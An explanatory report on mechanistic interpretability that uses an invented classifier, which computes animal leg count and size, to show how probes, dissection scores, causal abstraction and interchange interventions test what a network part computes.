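# Deciding what part of an image classifier computes, and when two computations are the same: leg count and animal size

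## A four-animal classifier and the terms needed to describe it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "horse". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how such a network gets from the picture to the answer. Researchers in the field say, for instance, that one part of a network detects curves and another detects dog heads.

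Suppose a researcher says that one part of a classifier computes how many legs an animal has and another part computes how big it is. The researcher is claiming both that each part computes the stated quantity and that the two computations are distinct. Either claim is harder to justify than it seems, partly because "computes" is vague and partly because leg count and size both depend on the picture containing an animal.

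### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network processes them in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant, adds up the products together with one further constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

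Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer (or the pixels, for the first layer), the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The result, a, is the unit's activation for that image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the units of InceptionV1, a much-studied classifier of photographs, in these terms. The last layer has one unit per class, usually without the ReLU. Its outputs are the class scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

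Stacking layers lets a network combine simple detectors into complicated ones. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for wheels and floppy ears in later layers. One unit in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top of its patch of the image with wheels at the bottom.

Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's errors on labelled pictures, using a general-purpose method such as gradient descent. Torralba, Isola and Freeman write in *Foundations of Computer Vision* that such methods have largely replaced the special-purpose algorithms of earlier years. Nobody chooses the detectors or assigns a job to any particular unit, so someone has to examine the units after training to find out what they detect.

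### The four animals

The next example is a much smaller classifier. It is invented, so its numbers are calculated rather than measured. It sorts pictures into five classes: sparrow, ostrich, cat, horse and "no animal". It first computes two intermediate quantities, leg count L and size S, where S is 1 for a small animal and 2 for a large one. Both L and S are 0 when the picture contains no animal. The last layer turns L and S into class scores.

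| Class | L | S | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 2 | 1 | 2L + S − 2.5 |
| Ostrich | 2 | 2 | 2L + 2S − 4 |
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 4L + S − 8.5 |
| Horse | 4 | 2 | 4L + 2S − 10 |
| No animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights in each row are that class's values of L and S, and the constant makes the nearest class score highest. For a picture of a cat (L = 4, S = 1), the scores are 8.5 for cat, 8 for horse, 6.5 for sparrow, 6 for ostrich and 0 for no animal, so the classifier outputs "cat".

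Leg count alone does not identify the animal, because cat and horse both have L = 4, and sparrow and ostrich both have L = 2. Size alone does not either, because sparrow and cat both have S = 1, and ostrich and horse both have S = 2. A zero in either quantity is enough to show that there is no animal. Each class has a different pair of values, so L and S together identify the class.

### Units and directions

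The tidiest version of this network has one unit whose activation is L and another whose activation is S. But it could just as well have a unit P that outputs L − S and a unit Q that outputs L + S:

| Picture | P = L − S | Q = L + S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparrow | 1 | 3 |
| Ostrich | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 3 | 5 |
| Horse | 2 | 6 |
| No animal | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit matches leg count or size, but both quantities can still be computed from the two units, since L = (P + Q)/2 and S = (Q − P)/2. The last layer only needs different weights to produce the same scores. The cat score becomes 1.5P + 2.5Q − 8.5, which is still 8.5 for a cat.

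This is why researchers talk about directions as well as units. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. Leg count lies along the direction (1, 1), because each extra leg adds 1 to P and 1 to Q, and size lies along (−1, 1). The two directions are at right angles, as in the tidy version, but the arrangement has turned by 45 degrees and stretched a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the architecture determines the axes and training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match.

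*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special and may encourage features to line up with them. Features sometimes do line up with units. For example, the curve-detecting units of InceptionV1 have one function, and *Curve Detectors* concludes from experiments on them that any second function would have to be rare.

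In this report, a feature is a property of the input, such as leg count, that the network represents and uses. Researchers define the word in different ways. Olah and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as any function of the input that outputs a single number. By that definition, L − S is as much a feature as L. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, found that sort of definition unsatisfactory because it doesn't distinguish a car detector from a detector for an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats.

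### More features than units

Many real units respond to arbitrary-looking mixtures. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether these had some subtle property in common, they generated images that drive the unit as high as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shared property. Such a unit is called polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the term only if, in addition to high activations, changing the unit's activation alters the network's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

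A rotation like the one from L and S to P and Q would produce polysemantic units, and so would superposition. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Olah and colleagues traced what looks like a case of this in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature is spread across a number of units that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

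Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, which stores two yes-or-no features in one number. The features are "car" and "dog", each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the layer holds only h = car − dog. ReLU(h) then recovers the car and ReLU(−h) recovers the dog. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is independently present in 1% of pictures, both are present in 1 in 10,000, and the two ReLUs account for about 99% of the variation in each feature. A decoder without the ReLU accounts for only half, however rare the features are. Three features fit into two dimensions similarly, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Any one of them alone can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength cancel to zero.

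Representing more features than there are dimensions therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks with artificial data. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were usually present, it represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it represented more of them, using directions that overlapped.

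Leg count and size are poor candidates for this kind of sharing because every animal has both. Unit P alone applies the car-and-dog scheme to them, and it outputs 0 for both an ostrich and no animal. Unit Q alone does better because its five values are all different, so a lookup table could recover both quantities from it. But as Q increases through 3, 4, 5 and 6, the size alternates between small and large, and no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can reproduce this pattern. A unit can therefore encode a quantity in a form that the next layer cannot easily use.

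It is unclear how much superposition real networks contain. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of a trained network's polysemanticity comes from superposition and how much from rotated axes or training noise. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) takes units that respond to several visual features as strong evidence of superposition. That inference seems hasty, because P and Q each respond to two features without any superposition.

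### Subnetworks

A subnetwork is a part of the network that a researcher treats as doing one job. The researcher may identify it by its units, by directions in activation space, or by its weights. In the tidy version of the four-animal classifier, the leg-count subnetwork could be the unit for L and the earlier units and weights that feed it. In the version with P and Q, a direction in that layer represents only leg count, but no single unit does.

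Trained classifiers sometimes have parts that specialise. Some layers of InceptionV1 split into parallel branches, and Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 of the curve-related units in one layer were in a single branch, which held 96 of the layer's 480 units. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰. That branch also applies larger filters than its neighbours, which could be the cause, but the branch with the same filter size in the adjacent layer specialises in colour, so filter size is probably not the whole explanation.

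### Four meanings of "it computes leg count"

In the loosest sense, a part of the classifier computes leg count if its outputs match the number of legs: 2 for sparrows and ostriches, 4 for cats and horses, and 0 when there is no animal. A part that doesn't use the legs could still produce matching outputs on ordinary photographs of these four animals, by outputting 2 for feathers, 4 for fur and 0 for neither.

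A stronger claim is that the steps amount to counting. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) write in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that exact counting requires locating the relevant objects and keeping a running total. They tested five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on images of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The models had scored perfectly on a check with unaltered pictures, but they gave the right number of legs about 1% of the time for the altered birds and 2.5% for the altered mammals.

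Newer models do better on a broader test of the same kind, though still not well. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, changing the number of ears, wheels, legs and other parts. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people. In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that subject, which is hard to explain as inaccurate counting. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, so recognising the subject appears to cause at least some of the errors.

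These systems are far larger than a plain classifier, and the scores measure only their final answers, not any internal part. Still, the results show that in practice a system can produce values that match the correct counts without counting, and that accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot distinguish the two.

Another claim is that these particular weights carry out the steps. Different weights can carry out the same steps. Once Olah and colleagues understood how InceptionV1 detects curves, they set the weights of a new curve detector by hand to follow the same procedure, and it behaved much like the original. Knowing the procedure is therefore not enough to locate it in a given network. The four-animal classifier might contain two leg counters, only one of which feeds the class scores. Finding out which would take an intervention, such as switching one off.

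Finally, "computes leg count" can mean that the result stands for leg count. Olah compares a network's weights to a computer program and its activations to the program's memory, and argues that a variable ultimately gets its meaning from how the rest of the program uses it. In the four-animal classifier, the last layer uses L to separate the sparrow and the ostrich from the cat and the horse, and any of them from an empty scene. The same weights would work equally well if L meant "bird" when it was 2 and "mammal" when it was 4. Having two legs and being a bird are coextensive here, meaning they are true of exactly the same animals. So even if part of the network really does locate legs and add them up, the rest of the network might be using the result as a bird-or-mammal label.

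For any two parts of a network, we can ask what each computes and whether they compute the same thing. The leg counter and the feather-and-fur detector agree on every ordinary photograph of the four animals, but whether they perform the same computation depends on how we define "the same".

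## What shows that a subnetwork tracks leg count

A subnetwork tracks leg count if its output follows the number of legs, even in pictures where that number is unusual. Tracking is weaker than computing because it does not specify which steps produce the output. But it requires more than correct counts on ordinary photographs, which a detector for feathers and fur can also produce. Researchers usually start by observing the network without changing it. They look at the images that most strongly activate a unit, measure how well the unit's activity matches labelled concepts, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to read leg count from the activations.

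### Rival readings of a leg-count unit

A unit's output may match the number of legs for ordinary photographs of the four animals even if the unit doesn't count legs. It might instead count vertical strokes under a body, or output 2 for any bird and 4 for any mammal. It could even measure the length of the visible outline, since legs have long edges and the photographs may show every animal at a similar scale. "Leg count" can also mean either the number of legs in view or the number the animal has.

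Altered pictures can distinguish these hypotheses. The table gives the output each hypothesis predicts, with the outline hypothesis scaled so that it predicts 4 for an ordinary horse.

| Picture | Legs in view | Legs the animal has | Vertical strokes | Animal type | Outline length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary horse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Horse with two legs behind a wall | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Under 4 |
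| Three-legged cat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Less than for an ordinary cat |
| Kitchen table | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Depends on its size |
| Horse standing over two posts | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 or more |
| Horse at half the size | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

No single picture can show that a subnetwork tracks leg count. The half-hidden horse can show whether it responds to visible legs or to animal type, but not whether it responds to legs or to vertical strokes. The kitchen table can distinguish legs from strokes, unless the subnetwork also counts furniture legs. In that case, the horse over two posts is the better test.

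The edit should change only the leg count. CounterCount (Alzahrani et al.), for example, kept the viewpoint, background and lighting the same within each pair of images. It also found that vision-language models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the edit removed parts, and 22–36% of the time when it added them. A three-legged cat is therefore more likely than a five-legged one to expose a system that infers leg count from animal type.

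Outline length is harder to control, and researchers who study how networks respond to numbers of dots have the same problem. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used pictures of one to seven circles, with the total area constant in some sets and the total circumference constant in another. Equal circles can't keep both constant as their number changes. With a fixed total area, the total circumference of n circles grows with √n, so four circles have twice the circumference of one, while with a fixed total circumference, the total area shrinks as 1/n. A unit that responds the same way to four circles in both kinds of set tracks neither area nor circumference.

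*NumerosityVLM* (2026) applies similar controls to vision-language models and adds a condition that packs more objects into a region of roughly fixed perimeter. For legs, the simplest equivalent is to draw four-legged animals with legs half as long as those of two-legged animals, which keeps the total length of the legs' edges about the same.

### Images that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. A related method, feature visualization, optimizes an artificial image to activate the unit, as Olah and colleagues did with the cat-and-car unit. Photographs show what the unit responds to in practice, while an optimized image gives causal evidence, because everything in it is there to raise the activation.

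Neither helps much with the leg-count unit. Its top photographs would all be of cats and horses, which every rival hypothesis also predicts. A unit that counts legs should also output 2 for a bird and 3 for a three-legged cat, but those pictures never rank high enough to be included.

Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors of InceptionV1 more thoroughly. They drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each unit fired only near its expected orientation and never strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. They also used the weights to trace how earlier line and curve detectors feed each unit and how later circle and spiral detectors use it. They concluded that curves cause these units to fire.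 The equivalent test for leg count would use a series of drawings that differ only in the number of legs, from zero to six.

The same essay describes a unit that detects dog heads facing either way. The weights provide evidence that the unit doesn't simply respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, an explanation that its top images alone can't rule out. Over several layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later unit then responds to either. Earlier in the pathways, units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Some more direct connections bypass this arrangement, so the jumble may still contribute a little.

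Even the location of a feature's highest activation can be misleading, because the feature may also depend on other parts of the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied vision transformers, which mix information from across the whole image. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. One resulting feature seemed to respond to open mouths. When they traced its activation back to the parts of the image that caused it, they found that it also depended on eyes and a nose, so they called it a "roaring face" feature. Similarly, a feature that is most active on a horse's legs could also depend on the horse's head, in which case it may track animal type rather than leg count.

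### Scores against labelled concepts

Looking at images leaves the judgement to the researcher. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaces that judgement with a score. They studied VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit they marked the image positions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate program marked the positions that showed each of 1,825 concepts, such as "airplane" or "head". The score for a unit and a concept is:

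IoU = (positions marked for both) / (positions marked for either)

Each unit takes the label of its highest-scoring concept if that score is at least 4%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with a score of 9.0%, even though the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield". On a different set of photographs, a threshold on this unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

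A high score shows that a unit's activation coincides with a concept in those photographs, but concepts that coincide with each other there get the same score. Suppose we call the leg-count unit active when it outputs more than 3.5, and score whole pictures rather than positions. On ordinary photographs of the four animals, it scores 100% for both "four-legged" and "mammal". Now suppose 10 of 100 mammals have three legs. A unit that follows leg count scores 100% for "four-legged" and 90% for "mammal", and a unit that follows animal type scores the reverse. If one mammal in 1,000 has three legs, the gap shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, which a few labelling mistakes could hide.

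The choice of score also matters. If one picture in 100 shows a horse, a unit that never fires still agrees with the label "horse" on 99% of pictures, but its IoU is zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that some scores fail basic checks with missing or extra labels, and traces the failures to this kind of imbalance. Failing these checks is a reason to distrust a score, though a bad score can still pass them.

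Scores for number selectivity usually measure whether a unit's activation varies with the number and with nothing else. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examines an influential experiment of this kind, in which Nasr and colleagues showed an image classifier 336 pictures of dots. The pictures covered 16 numbers and came in three sets, one of which held total area and density constant. Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers but not between sets, and found 3,601 such units out of 37,632. At their 1% significance level, chance would produce about 376 units that seem to respond to number. But failing to detect an effect of the picture set is weak evidence that there is none, especially with only seven pictures for each number in each set.

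These units also appear without training. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined AlexNet, an older image classifier, before and after it was trained to classify photographs. In one layer, 7.7% of units were number-selective before training and 5.7% afterwards, although training made the number-selective units more sharply selective. Finding a number-selective unit therefore doesn't show that the network learned to use number.

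Bau and colleagues tested whether the network uses particular units by setting them to zero. Removing the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut balanced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 left balanced accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already separated a unit's effect on overall accuracy from its effect on single classes, and these results show why the two need to be measured separately.

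Removing the units shows that they matter for classifying ski resorts. Their labels could still be wrong, because a unit that detected any white ground would matter too.

### Concepts found without labels

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled, and few datasets label leg count. In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) find concepts without concept labels. They take 50 pictures of one class, divide each picture into regions with similar activations, and group similar regions from all the pictures into concepts. They repeat this for several layers. To link a concept to one in a later layer, they find the direction in activation space that distinguishes the earlier concept from random images. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step in that direction would bring the activations closer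 to the later concept.

In a network that recognised tow trucks, the concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt combined into "wheel on the road". Across 50 classes, the number of concepts fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. Suppressing a randomly chosen concept at each of four layers reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, so the concepts correspond to something the network uses.

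For horses, this method might well find a concept of "leg". It could not find leg count, because it uses one class at a time and nearly every horse has four legs. Pooling all four animals would make leg count vary, but only together with animal type.

### Probes

Researchers can use a probe to find a quantity that no single unit holds. They record a layer's activations for many pictures and the correct leg count for each, then train the probe to predict leg count from the activations. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For units P and Q, for example, both weights would be ½. High accuracy on new pictures shows that the layer contains enough information for that kind of probe to predict leg count.

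A probe can predict leg count accurately even if the network doesn't use leg count. For example, a layer might have one unit per animal, each outputting 1 for its own animal and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights of 2 for sparrow and ostrich and 4 for cat and horse would predict leg count perfectly, though nothing in the network computes leg count. The probe learned those numbers from its own training labels. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, using artificial data, that probes could predict a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it.

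The vision-language models that Vo and colleagues tested almost never gave the right leg count for animals with an extra leg. Yet linear probes on vision encoders, the parts of such models that process the picture, reached 95.26% on leg counting. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the five tested models, so the encoders presumably came from other models. Vo and colleagues suggest that the encoder captures the legs but the language model's bias toward the usual number overrides this information. That seems plausible, but an image generator added the extra legs, so a probe trained on these pictures could learn to detect traces of editing instead. Testing the probe on pictures edited somewhere other than the legs would help rule this out.

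A powerful probe can also memorise its answers. To address this for language models, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a randomly chosen tag. A probe can only learn the random tags by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which is different from the selectivity of a unit.

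| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved its result mostly by memorising.

For leg count, the control task would assign a random number to each species, but four species are far too few for this. A linear probe on L and S can perfectly learn 14 of the 16 ways to label four animals with a 2 or a 4. In the other two, which group sparrow with horse and ostrich with cat, it gets three of the four animals right. Its average control accuracy is 96.9%, so even a perfect leg-count probe has a selectivity of only about 3 points. With hundreds of species, the random numbers would be much harder to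 learn.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. Random tags are easier to learn from a layer that identifies each word clearly, and the same would be true of a layer that identifies each species.

High selectivity doesn't establish that a layer encodes leg count, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that a layer genuinely encodes a property. Suppose a layer holds only the information that distinguishes birds from mammals. Across hundreds of species, a probe could read 2 or 4 legs from it almost perfectly but would do little better than chance on numbers assigned to the species at random. Its selectivity would be high, even though the layer encodes animal type rather than leg count. Control tasks guard against memorising, but only unusual pictures, in which animal type and leg count don't match as they normally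 do, can separate the two properties.

Cho and colleagues used such pictures to find an effect of training that another test had barely shown. In the first test, a linear classifier using AlexNet's activations could tell which of two pictures had more dots 84.5% of the time before AlexNet was trained and 85.4% afterwards, so training seemed to make almost no difference. The second test was to tell which picture had the higher proportion of white dots, using pairs in which that picture had fewer white dots in total. Accuracy was 49.9% for the untrained network, no better than guessing, and 60.6% for the trained one.

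They also found that two quantities can be easy to read without being independent. In 12 trained networks, they altered the activations to change the angle between the directions for number and for proportion. This barely changed the probes' accuracy, but at smaller angles, removing the directions for one quantity interfered more with reading the other. Accurate probes for leg count and size would therefore not show that the network represents them independently.

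### Defining a feature by what changes it

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define a visual feature by what happens when the picture is altered. They point out that a barometer predicts the weather, but moving its needle does not change the weather. They construct a similar case with images. One hidden cause puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes some behaviour T more likely. Another hidden cause puts in a horizontal bar, and the bar itself makes T more likely. In the unaltered images, both bars predict T equally well, so a definition based on prediction would treat them alike. But only drawing in a horizontal bar affects T.

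Their definition instead groups images by the effect of showing them. Images i and j belong together if

P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

where man(I = i) means changing the image to i while leaving the hidden causes alone. The visual cause of T is the variable that records which group an image belongs to. To change one feature, the experimenter must choose an edit that keeps the other relevant features constant, which is not always possible.

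For a unit in a classifier, T is the unit's activation. The activation depends only on the pixels, so there are no hidden causes, and prediction and manipulation agree across all possible pictures. They differ in practice because ordinary photographs include so few of those pictures. On this definition, a unit tracks leg count if all pictures with three legs give one activation, all pictures with four give another, and so on, whatever else they show. No real unit is likely to meet that standard exactly, so a researcher has to decide how much variation to allow. The definition still rightly commits a researcher who calls something a leg-count unit to a prediction about how it responds to pictures of three-legged cats and half-hidden horses.

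The definition covers only what activates the unit, not how the unit affects the rest of the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the image regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for an aircraft classifier's answer more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and never changed the final answer. The regions mattered, but the network evidently had other ways of using them. Finding out whether a classifier relies on its leg-count unit therefore requires changing the unit itself, for instance with an interchange intervention, which sets the unit to the value it takes on another picture.

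## Testing leg count and size by intervention

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one picture, the base, but replace an internal value with the one computed from another picture, the source. If a unit carries leg count to the rest of the classifier, giving it the value from an ostrich source should make the network classify a cat base as a two-legged, cat-sized animal. Ablation gives a less specific prediction, because switching off a useful unit should make the network's answers worse but needn't produce any particular answer.

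### A causal model and a map

To predict the effect of each swap, the researcher first writes down a small causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. For the four-animal classifier, the variables are the picture X, leg count L, size S and class Y:

L = f(X), S = g(X), Y = c(L, S)

The function c takes a leg count and a size and returns the matching class, so c(2, 1) is "sparrow". The model is a hypothesis about which intermediate quantities the network computes. It does not specify how the network computes them, such as how f gets leg count from pixels.

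If the causal model is a correct simplification of the network, it is called a causal abstraction of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this using an alignment between the two. The alignment assigns a separate group of units to each variable and ignores any units left over. It also translates each group's activations into values of the variable, so activations of 3.9 and 4.1 might both mean four legs. Let τ translate a state of the network into a state of the causal model, and let ω translate a change to the network into a change to the model. The model is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i that the alignment covers,

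τ(network's state under i) = model's state under ω(i)

So changing the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the change and applying it to the model.

Researchers can construct the translation from the inputs, as Geiger and colleagues do, rather than choose it by hand. For example, whatever activation the leg-count group has for an ostrich stands for L = 2. The construction fails if one activation would have to stand for two values. Unit P, which holds L − S, outputs 0 for both an ostrich (L = 2) and an empty scene (L = 0), so P alone can't be aligned with leg count.

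### A cat with an ostrich's leg count

The table shows what happens in the tidy version of the classifier when the base is a cat and the source is an ostrich.

| Taken from the ostrich | L | S | Causal model's answer | Network's top two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | Cat | Cat 8.5, horse 8 |
| Leg count | 2 | 1 | Sparrow | Sparrow 2.5, ostrich 2 |
| Size | 4 | 2 | Horse | Horse 10, cat 9.5 |
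| Both | 2 | 2 | Ostrich | Ostrich 4, sparrow 3.5 |

The network's output matches the causal model's every time. The single swaps are the most informative, because the network outputs "sparrow" or "horse" when neither picture contains either animal. It does this by combining one pictured animal's leg count with the other's size.

A network that stores whole animals would behave differently. Suppose it has the earlier layer with one unit per animal, and it outputs the animal whose unit is most active, or "no animal" if every unit outputs 0. Swapping both the cat unit and the ostrich unit gives "ostrich". Swapping only the cat unit gives "no animal", and swapping only the ostrich unit gives a tie between cat and ostrich. No swap gives "sparrow" or "horse", because the sparrow and horse units output 0 for both pictures.

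The earlier probe, with weights of 2 on the bird units and 4 on the mammal units, predicts leg count from this layer perfectly. The smallest change to the layer that makes the probe predict 2 for a cat sets the sparrow and ostrich units to −0.1, the cat unit to 0.8 and the horse unit to −0.2. The network still outputs "cat" after this change, so it does not use the probe's direction as leg count, even though the direction contains that information.

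Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer. For N swaps,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = model's answer after the matching swap]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Using the same picture as base and source changes nothing, so the score then only compares the two systems' ordinary answers.

Interchange accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from the four animals. In 8 of these, the leg counts are equal and swapping L should change nothing, so even a unit that the network ignores scores 50%. Replacing the whole layer also scores 50%, because it always produces the source animal, which is the right answer whenever the sizes are equal. An accuracy of 60% over all 16 pairs could therefore be only slightly better than the result of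 either intervention. Both interventions score zero on the four pairs that differ in both leg count and size, such as cat and ostrich.

### Learning which directions to swap

In the version of the classifier with units P and Q, swapping single units gives misleading results. A cat has P = 3 and Q = 5, and an ostrich has P = 0 and Q = 4. Replacing only the cat's P with the ostrich's gives "ostrich", and replacing only the cat's Q gives "cat". Neither swap gives "sparrow" or "horse", even though the network uses leg count and size exactly as before.

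The researcher can solve this by swapping values along directions. For the cat, the researcher computes L = (P + Q)/2 = 4 and S = (Q − P)/2 = 1, replaces L with the ostrich's value of 2, and converts back to P = 1 and Q = 3. These are a sparrow's activations, and the network outputs "sparrow". Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

In a real network, nobody knows the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search learns them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works for a linear map:

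1. Choose how many dimensions of the layer to give each variable, and start with an arbitrary rotation W of the activations.
2. Run the network on a base and a source picture, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Replace the base's leg-count coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent to make the causal model's answer for that swap more likely, keeping the network's weights fixed.
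5. Repeat for many pairs, then measure interchange accuracy on new ones.

The altered activations are h′ = Wᵀ · swap(W·h_base, W·h_source). For P and Q, the search has to find only one angle, and 45 degrees works. A rotation of a 512-unit layer has 130,816 adjustable angles, and the search tunes them all to produce the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so a good score on the training pairs alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

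### A test on images: inside, contact and number

No published experiment appears to apply these tests to leg count and size. The nearest one on images is in *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), which tested whether networks implement two parts of a task in separate sets of weights. The experiment removed weights rather than swapping activations.

In each task, the network saw four images of simple shapes and had to pick the one that broke a rule. Each rule combined two of three conditions, which Lepori and colleagues call subroutines: one shape is inside another, two shapes touch, or the image contains a certain number of shapes. Under the inside-and-contact rule, three images showed a shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth failed at least one condition. An equivalent rule for animals could be "four-legged and large". The network would see three horses and either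 an ostrich, to test leg count, or a cat, to test size.

After training a network on a combined rule, Lepori and colleagues froze its weights and learned a mask, which marks each weight as kept or set to zero. They trained the mask so that the remaining weights could perform one subroutine, such as "inside", whether or not the shapes touched. A small penalty for each weight kept favored smaller subnetworks.

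They then used two tests. In the inside test, the odd image had touching shapes with neither inside the other. In the contact test, it had one shape inside another without touching. Guessing gives 25%. If the two subroutines are separate, the accuracies should follow this pattern:

| Weights in use | Inside test | Contact test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | High | High |
| "Inside" subnetwork only | High | About 25% |
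| Everything except that subnetwork | About 25% | High |

A network that has only learned the combination, like a template for the whole image, should instead score equally on both tests in each row. The measure is accuracy on the subnetwork's own subroutine minus accuracy on the other one. If the subroutines are separate, this difference should be positive for the subnetwork alone, up to 75 points, and negative after the subnetwork is removed.

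Lepori and colleagues tried three image architectures, training three networks of each architecture per rule. The vision transformers didn't learn the tasks well enough to test. Their best accuracy was 86% on number-and-contact and 54% or less on the other two rules. The other two architectures, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. Of the 18 convolutional networks, 17 exceeded 99% accuracy and one reached 75.9%.

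The subnetworks alone did significantly better on their own subroutine in every case. The results after removal were less consistent. This table shows where the difference was significant at the 5% level:

| Rule | Subnetwork removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
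| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| Number and contact | Number | No | No |

With only three networks per rule, a negative result is weak evidence against separation. BERT-Small, a small language model, gave significant results for three of four grammatical subroutines. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in BERT-Small but had no clear effect on the image networks.

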